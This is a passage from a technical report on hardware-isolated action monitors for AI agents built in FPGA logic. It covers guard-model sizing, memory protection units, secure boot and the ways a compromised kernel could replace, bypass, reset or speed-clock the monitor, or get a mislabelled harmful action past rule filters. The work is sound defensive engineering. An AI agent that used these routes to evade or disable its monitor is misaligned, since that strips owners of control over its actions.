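The guard model is roughly 150 times too big for the ZU5EV and over three times too big for the largest Versal chip. Stronger compression wouldn't make it fit on either. Some recent models restrict every weight to −1, 0 or 1, which takes about 1.58 bits per weight, but a billion such weights would still need about 1,600 Mb. The calculation also leaves out the working memory the model needs to process text.

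### How fast a guard model can answer

If the weights don't fit on the chip, the chip has to read them from external memory. A language model produces text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word on average, and the chip has to read essentially all the weights again for each new token. The maximum speed in tokens per second is therefore the memory bandwidth divided by the size of the weights.

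The processor module on the KV260, an inexpensive development board, has 26.6 Mb of on-chip memory according to a Xilinx product brief, the same as the ZU5EV. The board's external memory transfers 64 bits at a time, 2.4 billion times a second, or 19.2 GB per second. The one-billion-parameter model needs 0.5 GB per token, so this bandwidth limits it to about 38 tokens, or 29 words, per second.

*Pushing up to the Limit of Memory Bandwidth and Capacity Utilization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that can be used to check this method, in which LLaMA2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, ran on a KV260 at 4 bits per weight. The simple division predicts at most 5.5 tokens per second, and the paper calculates a maximum of 5.8. The measured speed was 4.9, about 85% of the paper's maximum. At the same efficiency, the smaller guard model would produce about 32 tokens, or 24 words,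 per second.

Later work supports the link between speed and bandwidth. *Hummingbird* (2025) reports 4.8 tokens per second for an eight-billion-parameter model on the KV260 and 8.6 on a board with 34.1 GB per second. The second board has 1.78 times the bandwidth and ran the model 1.79 times as fast. But reaching the ceiling takes careful engineering. Li and colleagues list two earlier designs for small FPGA boards that reached only 8% and 15% of their ceilings.

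For a monitor, input processing time matters more than output speed. A verdict can be a single token, but the model must first process the tool call, the policy and any relevant history. It can process many input tokens together, so each weight it fetches serves several of them. *PD-Swap* (2025) explains that computation then becomes the main limit, whereas external memory accesses take up most of the time when the model generates output.

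*TeLLMe v2* (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured both stages on a KV260 board. The model was close to guard-model size, with 0.73 billion parameters and weights of −1, 0 or 1. The board processed up to 143 input tokens per second and produced up to 25 output tokens per second, on less than 5 watts. The first output token appeared after 0.45 seconds for a 64-token input and 0.96 seconds for a 128-token input.

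A 128-token input is under 100 words, which might cover a shell command and a sentence of policy. A more realistic 500 tokens would take at least 3.5 seconds at the same rate. The monitor could process the fixed policy once and keep the intermediate results, but these also take memory. Li and colleagues set aside 264 MB for up to 1,024 tokens with their larger model.

Li and colleagues' design would be much slower for this purpose, because they built it for generating text. Its main computing unit has 128 multipliers running at 300 MHz, enough for only five or six tokens per second, whether reading input or generating text. A 128-token request would take more than 20 seconds. Input speed is therefore important when choosing a circuit for a guard model, though many papers on FPGA language models don't emphasise it.

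A delay of a few seconds is tolerable before a bank payment, but it could double the time each step takes for a coding agent that makes hundreds of small calls. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) suggests sorting requests first, because many actions can be checked without reasoning about their meaning. Fixed rules in programmable logic could decide the clear cases in microseconds and send only the rest to a guard model. However, a harmful action that the rules classify as routine would never reach the model.

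### What external memory costs the monitor

On the KV260, the external memory connects to the processor's side of the chip. Li and colleagues' accelerator reached it through four of the chip's AXI ports, and the model took up 93.3% of the 4 GB. That left no room for Linux, so they ran the board without an operating system, and it could not have hosted an agent's software as well.

A one-billion-parameter guard model would leave about 3.5 GB of memory free, so it could share the board with Linux. But it would depend on memory that the main processor also uses. Unless a protection unit blocks the processor from the region holding the weights, an attacker who controls the kernel could alter the guard model without touching the circuit that runs it. The guard model and the main processor would also compete for memory bandwidth, since a well-designed accelerator uses most of it while generating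 output. Sharing also leaks information. Memory traffic can reveal something about the work in progress, and researchers have identified what an accelerator was running from electrical current readings alone.

In Li and colleagues' system, the processor cores convert the input text into tokens and pass them to the programmable logic. This is sensible for an accelerator, whose user has no reason to deceive it, but in a monitor it would give a compromised kernel another way to swap requests. To prevent this, either the logic must do the conversion or the monitor must itself release the exact text it checked.

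A board can avoid the shared memory by wiring separate memory chips to the programmable logic. Large FPGA cards carry their own high-bandwidth memory, and *SwiftKV* (2026) reports 81.5 tokens per second for a seven-billion-parameter model on a card with 460 GB per second of memory bandwidth. Qiao and colleagues price such hardware at over $10,000, compared with $248 for a KV260. Most owners of an embedded chip must in practice choose between a small check that stays entirely in on-chip memory and a more capable one that shares memory with the software it monitors.

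### Proposals and working systems

Several people have proposed running checks on agents in FPGA hardware, with varying amounts of evidence. Melchior describes a system with a checker for agent actions, a text filter and a kill switch. The abstract lists specifications (validation of an action in under 5 nanoseconds, 10,000 prohibited patterns at once, 16,384 agents, and termination of an agent in under a microsecond) but reports no measurements from a working device.

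At the stated clock speed of 200 MHz, 5 nanoseconds is one clock cycle. That is plausibly enough time to compare a few fields that are already in place, but not to scan a long command character by character. If the patterns averaged 20 characters and each character took one storage cell, 10,000 patterns would need 200,000 cells. The ZU5EV has 234,240, so the filter alone would use about 85% of them, though the largest chip in the family has over a million.

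*Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) proposes an FPGA layer for groups of agents such as drone swarms. Software would reduce each message to a compact record with a topic, an agent's identity, a confidence level, a timestamp and an expiry time. The FPGA would release a joint action only if enough agents had agreed within a set time window and, for sensitive steps, a person had approved. Borghoff and colleagues say they have no complete prototype, no results from turning the design into circuits, and no performance measurements. The design suits programmable logic because the records are small and regular. But the hardware would apply its rules to whatever labels the software assigned, so an agent that mislabelled a dangerous action could get it through.

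*Amygdalic Decision Architecture for Embedded AI Systems* (Sudhakar, 2026) avoids part of this problem by limiting the possible outputs. In the proposed design, an FPGA lookup table maps what a vision model detects to one of a fixed set of commands for motors and other actuators. The hardware cannot issue a command outside the set, even if the vision model is wrong. This works for a machine with a short list of possible movements, but a shell or a web browser has no such list.

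The hardware-isolated guardrails that companies and researchers have built in 2026 mostly use processors. In September, NVIDIA announced its Open Agent Safety Platform, which includes an enforcement layer that spans software and hardware (NVIDIA, 2026). *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (Uko, 2026) reports that over 100 industry partners are involved. A follow-up post (NVIDIA, 2026) introduces Sentry, which governs agents' access requests and contains threats from an isolated hardware layer "in milliseconds". This is NVIDIA's own figure for containment, which is a different task from judging whether a request is acceptable.

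*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed measurements. It runs the agent and its monitor in separate virtual machines, and uses security features of Arm processors to isolate them from each other and from the host's operating system. The agent's machine has no network or storage device of its own, so every file operation and connection has to go through the monitor, even if the agent takes over its own kernel. The monitor checks each request against the owner's policy, adds any credentials it needs and logs it.

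Abdollahi and colleagues measured performance on a development board that approximates the overhead of the Arm features. File operations and short network messages lost less than 15% in performance, while network bandwidth fell by half or more. This overhead comes from the isolation, and a guard model's response time would add to it.

Airlock's monitor can use the processor's ordinary memory, so it can run much larger checks than an on-chip circuit can. But the owner has to trust a full kernel, the monitor's software and the processor's firmware, which is far more code than Anderson's requirement of smallness suggests. The host still decides when the monitor runs and can delay it. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude denial of service from their guarantees and acknowledge that covert channels through shared hardware remain possible.

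## What stops the main processor from writing to the monitor

Programmable logic protects a monitor only if software on the main processor cannot change the monitor's registers or its private memory, which hold its rules, lists and keys. To change them, the software has to send a write request, which carries an address, some data and the ID of the component that sent it. On a Zynq UltraScale+, the request may fail because no wire leads to the monitor or because a circuit along the way blocks it. Software cannot add a wire, but whether a circuit blocks the request usually depends on settings that some software on the chip can change.

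### Whether an address leads there

A processor core can write only to things that have an address, and circuits in programmable logic have none by default. To give a circuit one, the designer has to attach a bus interface to it, connect the interface to one of the ports between the processor's side and the logic, and assign it a range of addresses. If a memory block connects only to the monitor's own circuits, software on the main processor cannot address it, even with full control of the kernel. Loading a different configuration file would remove this barrier, so the owner also has to control who can load one.

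Leaving out the wire requires no extra circuitry, but it makes the monitor harder to maintain. If the payment gate's list of approved suppliers has no address, adding a supplier means building and loading a new configuration. Many owners will want an easier way, such as connecting the list to another processor on the chip or having the gate accept only updates that carry the owner's digital signature. Either option creates a path that also needs protection.

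An engineer can also easily leave a path open by accident, for example by adding a bus interface to inspect the rules during testing and forgetting to remove it. The design tools list every address range they have assigned, so the owner can check the finished design for ranges that should not be there.

### The protection units

Where a path has to exist, a protection unit can restrict which components use it. The Zynq UltraScale+ has eight memory protection units and one peripheral protection unit (Xilinx, 2021). Six of the memory units control access to the external memory, one to the on-chip memory, and one to the controllers for disks and expansion cards.

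Each memory unit holds rules for up to 16 regions, each with its own list of permitted senders. Regions in external memory must start and end on 1 MB boundaries. The half-gigabyte guard model from the previous section would fit in one region, whose list could include only the monitor's circuit.

The owner would have to enter that rule in all six units, because each unit checks only the requests that arrive through its own connection to the shared memory. Two of them check requests from the interconnect that carries the main processor's memory traffic. The other four check requests from the programmable logic, the display controller, the circuits that copy data in bulk, and the low-power part of the chip.

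In the mode that Xilinx recommends, a memory unit marks a forbidden request as invalid and passes it to the memory controller, which rejects it. The peripheral protection unit diverts forbidden requests to an address reserved for them. It covers devices and the small buffers that processors use to send each other messages, and its regions can be much smaller than those of the memory units.

These units identify components by ID, and all four Cortex-A53 cores share one. The owner therefore can't reserve a core for trusted software that updates the monitor's rules, because the units would treat that software's writes and the agent's writes alike. Xilinx's remedy is to separate the cores in software, for example with a hypervisor, but then the monitor also depends on the software that separates them.

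The two real-time cores can have their own IDs, so they are better suited to this job. However, the interconnect that keeps the caches consistent issues some requests of its own under the first real-time core's ID. Xilinx suggests moving the trusted program to the second core or turning off cache coherency for the protected region.

None of the eight memory protection units controls access to the programmable logic. To protect a circuit there from the processor, the owner has to build another protection unit in the programmable logic, between the port and the circuit. AMD publishes a design for such a unit.

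### One refused write

AMD's *APU Fault Injection Test* (2022) documents what happens when the main processor tries to write to memory behind this extra unit. The test relies on TrustZone, an Arm technology that labels each bus request as secure or non-secure. According to AMD's *System Isolation* (2022), the main processor was non-secure in this setup, while one real-time core and the platform management unit, a small processor that handles power and errors, were secure. The write went as follows:

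1. A program on the main processor wrote to a memory block in the programmable logic that the designer had reserved for secure components.
2. The request crossed into the logic with the address, the main processor's ID and a non-secure label.
3. The protection unit found that the sender had no permission for that region and refused the write.
4. The unit sent an interrupt to the platform management unit, which reported the violation with the address and the sender's ID.

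The program then tried to unlock the protection unit by clearing its lock register. The unit ignored this write too, and the register still read as locked. The bus returned no error, so a test that only counted errors would have recorded the write as successful. Testing such a barrier therefore requires reading the value back.

The test shows that a correctly configured unit works as documented. It is weaker evidence that the unit would stop an attacker who searches for gaps, because AMD's test program made a few planned accesses and ran without an operating system. AMD's *LOCK Register* (2022) notes that even with the lock set, every component can still write to the registers that handle violation interrupts, so an absence of violation reports does not prove that nobody has tried. AMD suggests a stronger arrangement that blocks unauthorised components from the unit's whole configuration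 port.

Owners should run a test like this on their own design. Xilinx warns that for security features "system functionality is proof of nothing", because a monitor whose protection units are switched off works normally until someone attacks it.

### Writes that arrive through a device

The kernel controls devices that read and write memory on their own, such as network controllers and the circuits that copy data in bulk. An attacker who controls the kernel can send the write through one of these devices. The request then carries the device's ID, so a rule that blocked only the main processor would let it through. The owner should instead admit only the components that need access.

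The input/output memory management unit (IOMMU) adds a second check on devices. It gives each device a translation table and uses it to convert the device's addresses into physical ones. If the table has no entry for an address, the access fails. According to Xilinx's *Zynq UltraScale MPSoC SMMU*, this stops rogue accesses by devices, but the company's standard Linux packages leave the IOMMU switched off.

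Switching on the IOMMU does little by itself to protect an action monitor. Linux normally fills in the IOMMU's tables, which protects Linux from faulty devices, but a compromised kernel could add an entry that leads to the monitor's memory. The memory protection units would still check the resulting request. The IOMMU is an independent barrier only if trusted software fills in the tables at startup and then locks them.

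### Other circuits in the same logic

So far, the monitor has been the only circuit in the programmable logic. The owner may want to use the remaining space for other circuits, such as an image-processing accelerator for the agent. Gross found that isolation on a Zynq UltraScale+ could fail when untrusted circuits shared the logic.

The most dependable way to prevent this problem is for the monitor's owner to review every circuit in the configuration and ensure that nobody else can load one. Owners who have to share the logic can physically separate the circuits and control the bus requests that each one sends.

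#### Fences and checked routing

One wrong setting in the switches between the logic's wires, from a design error or a hardware fault, could join a wire in the accelerator to one in the monitor. AMD's isolation design flow is a method for preventing such connections. According to AMD's *Isolation Design Flow*, the method originated in government cryptographic systems and is meant to stop a fault in one part of a chip from spreading to another.

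The designer assigns each circuit to its own area and leaves a fence between the areas, which is a strip of the chip with no logic or switchable wiring. Signals that have to cross the fence use wires with no programmable switches inside it, which Xilinx's *Vivado Isolation Verifier* (2020) calls trusted routing. Xilinx measures the isolation of wiring by how many switches would have to fail to create an unintended connection, and the design flow aims to ensure that a single failure can't create one.

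A separate tool, the isolation verifier, checks the result in six steps. The first records the circumstances of the run. The next three check the plan before the tools lay out the circuit:

- Different areas do not share a bank of input and output pins. Xilinx describes this as a precaution that many designs can relax.
- Pins that belong to different areas are not next to each other on the chip's package.
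- The plan leaves a fence at least one unit wide between areas.

The last two steps check the finished layout. One looks for places where no valid fence separates logic from different areas, and the other looks for wiring in the fence that could breach the isolation after a single fault. AMD's *IDF_VIV2-5* (2023) points out that the check on placed logic can find no problems if run before the layout exists, so a clean report is meaningful only for the final version of the design. The designer can also exempt certain connections from the rules. The verifier lists these exemptions in its first step, and a reviewer should read that list.

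These checks are good evidence about wiring because they cover the whole layout rather than a sample. They do not examine what the circuits do, so a layout can pass every check even if the designer has deliberately connected the accelerator to the monitor's rule memory by trusted routing.

#### Controlling bus requests

A fence also does not limit what a circuit may request from the rest of the chip. Salamini, Alonso Salazar and colleagues, in *A Design Flow to Securely Isolate FPGA Bus Transactions in Heterogeneous SoCs*, address this part of the problem. Circuits in programmable logic normally set some of the labels on their own bus requests, including the TrustZone label, the priority and the use of the processor's caches. When several circuits share a port, the chip's protection units also cannot tell them apart. The design flow, presented at a conference in 2025, combines five components:

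- The AXI Enforcer sits next to each circuit and replaces these labels with values that the designer has fixed.
- The AXI ID Mapper gives each circuit its own set of IDs, so that the IOMMU can apply a separate translation table to each one, even on a shared port.
- A piece of startup firmware fills in the IOMMU's tables and then uses a memory protection unit to block access to its registers.
- A checking program compares the finished design with a file in which the designer has listed the permitted settings.
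- Secure boot verifies and decrypts the software and the configuration file before the chip uses them.

Salamini and colleagues tried the flow on a railway control system built from two identical boards. The boards compare their critical outputs, and a watchdog stops the system if they differ. On each board, the real-time cores handle the critical work through six interfaces in the programmable logic, including those for the brakes and traction. The Cortex-A53 cores run two virtual machines, each with a neural-network accelerator. One virtual machine monitors the driver's alertness and the other gathers data on rail condition. The chip has too few suitable ports to give each circuit its own, so the circuits have to share them.

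The flow added little overhead. Classifying an image took at most 62.39 milliseconds, 0.5% more than the 62.08 without the flow. The slowest 32 kB transfer took 87.28 microseconds, up from 86.70. The effect was larger for very small transfers, with 8-byte transfers losing about 14% of their bandwidth. The smallest version of the ID Mapper tested used 1,799 lookup tables, about 1.5% of those on a ZU5EV. The Enforcer used none because it only ties signals to constant values.

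Salamini and colleagues also had circuits attempt forbidden accesses to validate the isolation, but they measured only speed, power and area, so their results do not show how well the system would resist a determined attacker. The new components mainly protect memory and devices from circuits in the programmable logic, whereas a monitor in that logic needs protection from the main processor. For that, the flow relies on a conventional protection unit in front of each circuit.

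An action monitor that kept a guard model in external memory and shared the programmable logic with an accelerator would still benefit from the ID Mapper, which would let the IOMMU stop the accelerator from accessing the model's weights. The designer fixes the settings in advance, so the flow does not suit systems that swap circuits while running if the swap requires different settings.

### Who may change the settings

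The barriers described so far can fail in different ways. A missing wire or a fence is part of the configuration and doesn't change until someone loads a new configuration, while a protection unit's rules are values in registers. AMD's *Configuring XMPU Registers* (2025) explains that the boot loader writes these values at startup and can lock them until the next power-on reset. Without the lock, any secure component can rewrite them at any time.

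Secure components can include the main processor. On the Zynq UltraScale+, Linux usually runs in the non-secure state, but the same cores also run a small piece of Arm firmware in the secure state. An attacker who took over Linux would also have to take over this firmware to rewrite unlocked rules directly. Since we assume that all software on the main processor is untrusted, the owner has to lock the rules.

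| Barrier | Wire or setting | Who may change it while the chip is running |
|---|---|---|
| No bus connection to the monitor's private memory | Absent wire | Only someone who can load a configuration |
| Fence between circuits | Absent wire | Only someone who can load a configuration |
| The chip's memory protection units | Setting | Any secure component until locked, then nobody before a power-on reset |
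| The chip's peripheral protection unit | Setting | The platform management unit, if the owner gives it sole access |
| Protection unit built in the logic | Setting | Any component until locked, then only secure components on a list |
| IOMMU | Setting | Potentially any component that can reach its registers; with the lock used by Salamini and colleagues, only trusted privileged software |

The peripheral protection unit is an exception because locking it also prevents anyone from clearing its interrupts. Xilinx considers the lock impractical and instead lets only the platform management unit access the registers. The owner therefore also has to trust the platform management unit's firmware.

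AMD's *Isolation Configurations* notes that the isolation settings are disabled unless the designer turns them on. Xilinx's *Zynq UltraScale+ Isolation Configuration* describes an option that blocks access to every resource the designer has not assigned to part of the system, but advises against it for a basic setup. For an action monitor, the stricter option is usually worth the extra work, because any resource the designer forgets to assign stays blocked.

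Other software can undermine isolation settings even when they are correct. In two 2019 versions of Xilinx's tools, a restart feature that was on by default copied the unencrypted boot loader and the hash used to check its integrity into external memory. This conflicted with the isolation settings in Xilinx's own example. Xilinx issued a patch and included it in the tools from 2020 onwards. An owner should therefore repeat the isolation tests after every update to the tools or firmware.

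### Newer chips

AMD's newer Versal family uses the same kinds of barriers. AMD's *XMPU Instances* (2026) lists one protection unit for each external memory controller and others for on-chip memory and devices. One unit per controller may be easier to configure than the six separate entrances on the Zynq UltraScale+, although a chip with several controllers still needs a consistent rule in each. AMD's *Memory Address Protection* (2026) specifies that a forbidden write to on-chip memory produces a bus error and leaves the memory unchanged.

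AMD's *TrustZone Security* (2026) describes TrustZone on Versal as "software-controlled, hardware-enforced". Some components are permanently labeled secure or non-secure, while a register sets the label for others. The owner has to find out which applies to each component that can reach the monitor.

Versal also has an IOMMU, which works with Linux in much the same way. The fence method may not be available on Versal, since AMD's list of chips that support the isolation design flow includes the Zynq UltraScale+ but no Versal chip. Salamini and colleagues built their flow for the Zynq UltraScale+ and say others could adapt it to different platforms. We cannot tell from their measurements how much overhead it would add on Versal.

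### One permitted message

A monitor that accepted no writes at all would be useless, because it has to receive the actions it checks. Suppose the payment gate has an input buffer of 64 bytes and the main processor can write to nothing else in the gate. The buffer holds an account number of up to 34 characters, 8 bytes for the amount, 16 for the invoice number and 6 for the order number. This is a narrow opening, though still twice the size of the 32-byte buffers that the chip's processors use to exchange messages. A payment goes through it as follows:

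1. The host program writes the 64 bytes and signals that the message is complete.
2. The gate copies the message into its private memory and ignores the buffer until it has finished.
3. A parser, the circuit that splits the message into fields, reads each field from its fixed position. It rejects the message if, for example, the account number contains an invalid character.
4. The gate checks the account, the amount and the invoice. If all three pass, it builds the full payment order from its own copy and signs it.

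Every barrier in this section lets the message through, because the owner has permitted it. An attacker who controls the kernel can choose all 64 bytes, send them in any order, and change the buffer while the gate is working. The attacker could therefore exploit a design error in the gate, even though direct writes to the monitor are blocked. For instance, if the gate checked its private copy but built the order from the buffer, the attacker could get an unapproved payment signed. The timing of permitted traffic can also affect the monitor, even if every message is valid.

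The best defence is to give the parser, the most exposed part of the gate, very little to do. Each message is exactly 64 bytes long, so there is no length field for an attacker to falsify, and the parser can keep its place with a six-bit counter, which has only 64 possible values. If the counter addresses a separate 64-byte memory, the parser has no wire to the rules and so cannot write to them, which is the same kind of protection the private memory has.

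A small parser is also easier to verify. Testing every message is impossible, since 64 bytes allow 2^512 combinations. But the parser's behaviour depends on much less than the whole message. If it has 64 positions, four phases of work and one error flag, it has at most 512 control states. With 256 possible values for the next byte, that makes 131,072 cases. A formal verification tool can cover all of them and prove properties such as these:

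- The gate never reads the input buffer between copying a message and finishing with it.
- It never signs an order unless all three checks have passed for that copy.
- It always returns to its starting state after rejecting a message.

Most tool calls are harder to parse than payment orders. The Aegis monitor in the previous section handles arguments nested up to 32 levels deep. If each level can be either a list or a set of named fields, the parser has to store which of about 4.3 billion combinations it is in at full depth. Formal tools don't need to check each combination separately, but proofs become harder as the parser tracks more information. The owner can make the proofs easier by limiting the depth and length of requests, but the monitor will then reject some legitimate ones.

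A formal proof covers only the properties someone specified, and it applies to the design as written, not to the configuration file the tools generate from it. If the monitor is a guard model, formal checking can establish that the text arrives intact and cannot overwrite the model's weights, but not that the model will judge the text correctly.

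## Who can load, replace, reset or stop the monitor

The payment gate is protected only while the programmable logic holds a configuration that leaves out certain wires. On a Zynq UltraScale+, the logic loses its configuration when the power goes off, so the chip has to load it again at every start. Software can often load a different configuration while the system is running. Whoever controls loading can replace the monitor with a circuit that approves everything. An attacker who controls only the monitor's reset, clock or power can do less, but can still stop the monitor.

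### Secure boot, stage by stage

Secure boot is a chain of checks in which each piece of code verifies the next one before starting it. On the Zynq UltraScale+, the chain begins with read-only code inside the chip and with fuses, which are bits that the owner can set once and never clear. Gross and Xilinx's *Zynq Ultrascale+ MPSoC Security Features* describe the mode that Xilinx recommends:

1. At power-on, a hardware circuit hashes the read-only code of the platform management unit and compares the result with a stored value. The management unit then checks the read-only code of the configuration security unit, which handles keys and encryption, and starts it.
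2. The security unit reads the owner's primary public key from external storage and compares its hash with the one in the fuses. It uses this key to verify a secondary public key, whose ID must also match the fuses.
3. With the secondary key, the security unit verifies the signature on the first-stage boot loader.
4. The boot loader verifies the configuration file and sends it to the programmable logic through a loading port in the security unit.
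5. The boot loader verifies the Arm firmware and a second boot loader, which in turn verifies and starts Linux.

In step 4, the boot loader checks the file in blocks. If any check fails, it resets the programmable logic and stops, according to AMD's *Software*. AMD also recommends placing the configuration file directly after the boot loader in the boot image. That order suits an action monitor because the gate is in place before Linux or the agent starts. For Intel's Stratix 10, Gross recommends starting the processor and its memory protection before the logic, but to guard against a different danger, a hostile circuit attacking the processor.

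In Xilinx's example, the first-stage boot loader runs on a Cortex-A53 core in the main processor. Even if the owner treats all other software on that processor as untrusted, they have to trust the signed boot loader until it has loaded the monitor and locked the protection units. This is fairly safe because no agent is running yet, but a bug in the boot loader would undermine everything after it.

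The owner also has to set the fuses that make signatures compulsory. AMD (2022) warns that an attacker could take over authentication features that a customer has left unused, then run other code on the chip or lock the customer out. The chip can store the hashes of two primary keys, and Xilinx recommends using both slots. Gross showed that a hostile circuit in the programmable logic could enrol a new key in a slot left empty. The attacker would still have to get the owner to install a boot image signed with that key.

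### Loading a configuration after startup

The loading port is in the security unit, but after startup the platform management unit's firmware operates it. According to Xilinx's *Zynq Ultrascale+ MPSoC Secure bitstream programming from Linux*, a Linux program hands a configuration file to the kernel, the kernel passes the request to the Arm firmware, and the Arm firmware sends a message to the management unit, which programs the logic.

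Gross reported in 2023 that the Zynq-7000 and the Zynq UltraScale+ accepted unauthenticated configuration files through a port available to software, even after a fully authenticated boot. Xilinx had trusted the port because secure boot had verified the software using it. But secure boot checks software only when it starts, and an attacker may take control later. The attacker needed to run software on the main processor, but not necessarily with administrator rights. Software could also read back the current configuration, even if the chip had loaded it from an encrypted file.

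This attack starts on the processor, unlike most of those in Gross's thesis, so it applies directly to an action monitor. An attacker could replace the monitor, and could also read back its configuration to learn its rules and any signing key stored there.

#### Gross's remedy

Gross moved the loading software from the management unit to OP-TEE, a small operating system that runs in the secure state of the Cortex-A53 cores. Linux can still submit a file, but OP-TEE verifies and decrypts it before sending it to the port. The design rejects unsigned files, blocks readback, and disables a second loading port that circuits inside the programmable logic could otherwise use.

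Loading an encrypted 7 MB file took 867 milliseconds on average over 50 loads, compared with 465 milliseconds with Xilinx's method. The extra 0.4 seconds hardly matters for a monitor that its owner replaces a few times a year.

The remedy protects the monitor from an attacker who controls Linux. It fails under the stricter assumption that all software on the main processor is untrusted, because OP-TEE runs on the same cores. OP-TEE is also far too large to meet Anderson's requirement of smallness. *BYOTEE* (Armanuzzaman and Zhao, 2022) puts it at 277,000 lines of source code.

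#### What the vendor has changed

AMD has since tightened some defaults. It announced in *XilFPGA BSP Configuration Settings* (2022) that readback would be off by default from the 2023.1 release. The loading software also checks the chip's fuses before programming the logic, unless the owner has chosen to skip the check. The settings page does not specify whether the check refuses every unsigned file, so an owner should test this by trying to load one on a board with its fuses set. Run-time loading remains available. AMD's *FPGA Manager Solution* (2025) lists full and partial loading from Linux, with authentication as an option.

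In 2025, AMD disclosed a related flaw that Jean de Bonfils Lavernelle of Thales had reported. The management unit's firmware carried out requests without checking whether the processor that sent them had access to the memory involved. According to AMD's *Zynq™ UltraScale+™ SoC Overwriting Protected Memory Regions Through PMU Firmware*, the 2025.2 release adds the missing check, but the owner still has to switch it on and list the permitted address ranges. The same release can restrict services to secure callers, but by default it gives every caller full access.

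It is usually safest to build the management firmware without the run-time loading service, which AMD's settings allow. The owner should also deny untrusted processors access to the message channel that carries loading requests, as AMD advises. The peripheral protection unit has to block direct access to the loading port too, because Xilinx's libraries let a program running without Linux operate the port itself. Replacing the monitor then requires a signed boot image and a restart.

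Owners who need run-time loading should require a signed file and have the chip verify it in on-chip memory. Xilinx recommends this over verifying it in external memory, which other software might be able to change.

### Updating the monitor or fixing it for good

A separate security controller can take the main processor out of the loading path. AMD's *Security* explains that on Versal chips, a dedicated management controller verifies its own firmware, which then oversees the loading of everything else. Intel's Stratix 10 has a similar controller, and the owner can disable the debug port and make the controller use its internal clock. But a separate controller helps only if it applies the owner's policy to every request. The Zynq UltraScale+ already had separate processors for security and power management, but they still loaded unsigned files when Linux requested them.

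Flash-based FPGAs, such as Microchip's PolarFire family, keep their configuration in non-volatile cells on the chip, so they don't have to load it from outside at every start. The owner can lock programming, in some cases permanently. A monitor in fixed silicon has no loading path, so an attacker can't replace its circuit and its owner can't repair it.

The Zynq UltraScale+ has an alternative boot mode that relies on encryption without signatures. In this mode, the chip's read-only boot code failed to authenticate part of the boot image. According to a security advisory quoted by Cyware, fixing the flaw required a new version of the chip. Xilinx could only recommend using the signature-based mode or adding protection elsewhere in the system.

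Hardware signature checks can also fail. AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024) describes a flaw that let attackers load arbitrary configurations onto FPGAs that used signatures but did not enforce encryption. The flaw is relevant to designs that put the monitor on a separate FPGA.

| Where the monitor runs | Who can replace its circuit | How the owner repairs a flaw |
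|---|---|---|
| Programmable logic with run-time loading | Anyone whose file the loading software accepts | Load a new file, typically in about a second |
| Programmable logic loaded only at startup | Anyone who can sign a boot image | Install a new signed image and restart |
| Flash-based FPGA with locked programming | Anyone with the unlocking key, or nobody if the lock is permanent | Unlock and reprogram it, or replace the chip |
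| Fixed silicon | Nobody | Replace the chip |

For most action monitors, the second row, combined with separate signed rule updates, is a sensible compromise. Suppliers and attack patterns change often, while the circuits that parse and sign orders should rarely change. The owner could also build a maximum payment into the circuit. Someone who stole the rule-update key could then approve a false supplier but not raise the maximum.

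An updatable monitor also needs protection against its own old versions. A flawed version's signature remains valid after the owner discovers the flaw, so an attacker might reinstall that version, which Gross calls a rollback attack. The owner can defend against this by revoking the key that signed it. The Zynq UltraScale+ allows up to 32 revocations of secondary keys by its standard method and up to 256 by an enhanced method, which does not cover the first-stage boot loader. At one revocation a month, 32 would last less than three years and 256 more than 21 years.

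The chip's own signature check could also become insecure. It relies on RSA, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break, and the owner cannot add a newer method because the code is read-only.

### Control of reset, clock and power

An attacker who cannot replace the monitor may still be able to interrupt it. AMD's *Missing Use of the Secure Flag in Zynq™ UltraScale+™ SoC Trusted Firmware* (2025) reports that the Arm firmware ignored the security state of the software calling it, so non-secure software could potentially turn parts of the chip on and off. AMD rated the flaw's severity 8.6 out of 10 and corrected it in the 2025.2 release. The bulletin does not name the parts affected, so the monitor's owner should find out which software can request changes to the programmable logic's power, reset and clocks.

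These are mainly availability problems, but an interruption can also weaken the checks. If the payment gate's record of paid invoices is only in volatile memory, a reset erases it and the gate might approve a duplicate payment. The gate therefore has to block payments after a reset until it has recovered the record from storage and verified that the record is complete and up to date.

Clock speed can affect a rule in a similar way. Suppose a monitor allows 100 calls per minute and measures the minute by counting 12 billion cycles of a 200 MHz clock. If software raised the clock to 300 MHz, the count would finish in 40 seconds and the agent could make 150 calls per minute. A separate oscillator on the board, which no software can adjust, prevents this. It also removes one way for software to send signals through clock changes.

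### Heartbeats and fail-closed outputs

Engineers who build industrial machinery have long had to detect when a controller stops working. Intel's *AN 999* (2024) describes a motor-control design for its Agilex 7 chips with safety logic that can sit outside the main chip. The processor and the programmable logic each send a heartbeat, a regular signal that they are still running. The safety logic checks that each heartbeat arrives within a set time window, neither too early nor too late.

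A heartbeat alone could miss a clock that has drifted slightly, so the safety logic also compares the clocks of the processor and the programmable logic with a fixed reference clock. The design also checks for errors in the stored configuration and for unsafe voltages or temperatures. It sends signals over complementary pairs of wires, which must always carry opposite values, so a wire stuck at one value produces an invalid pair.

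Complementary wires suit a fail-closed output. Suppose a monitor approves an action by setting wire A high and wire B low, and refuses by doing the reverse. If the monitor loses power, both wires go low, which the gate treats as a fault, so it blocks the action. With a single wire on which low meant "approve", the same power failure would let every action through.

Intel's design is for accidental faults, but an attacker who gains control of a heartbeat wire could imitate a simple pulse. The gate can instead send the monitor a random number and require an answer computed with a secret key. The answer should also depend on the checking circuit having processed a test request, because a separate timer could keep sending pulses after the checks had stopped.

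Even a secure heartbeat leaves a delay between a failure and its detection. If the gate stays open until a heartbeat is 12 milliseconds overdue, a gigabit link could carry 1.5 MB of unchecked data in that time, enough for a file of passwords. The gate should therefore require approval for each action, as the payment gate does, and use the heartbeat only to alert the owner.

### What remote attestation can prove

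Remote attestation lets another computer check what a device has loaded. As each part of the system starts, trusted code records a hash of it. A security module signs the hashes, and the remote computer compares them with the expected values. It normally includes a fresh random number in its request so that an attacker cannot replay an old answer.

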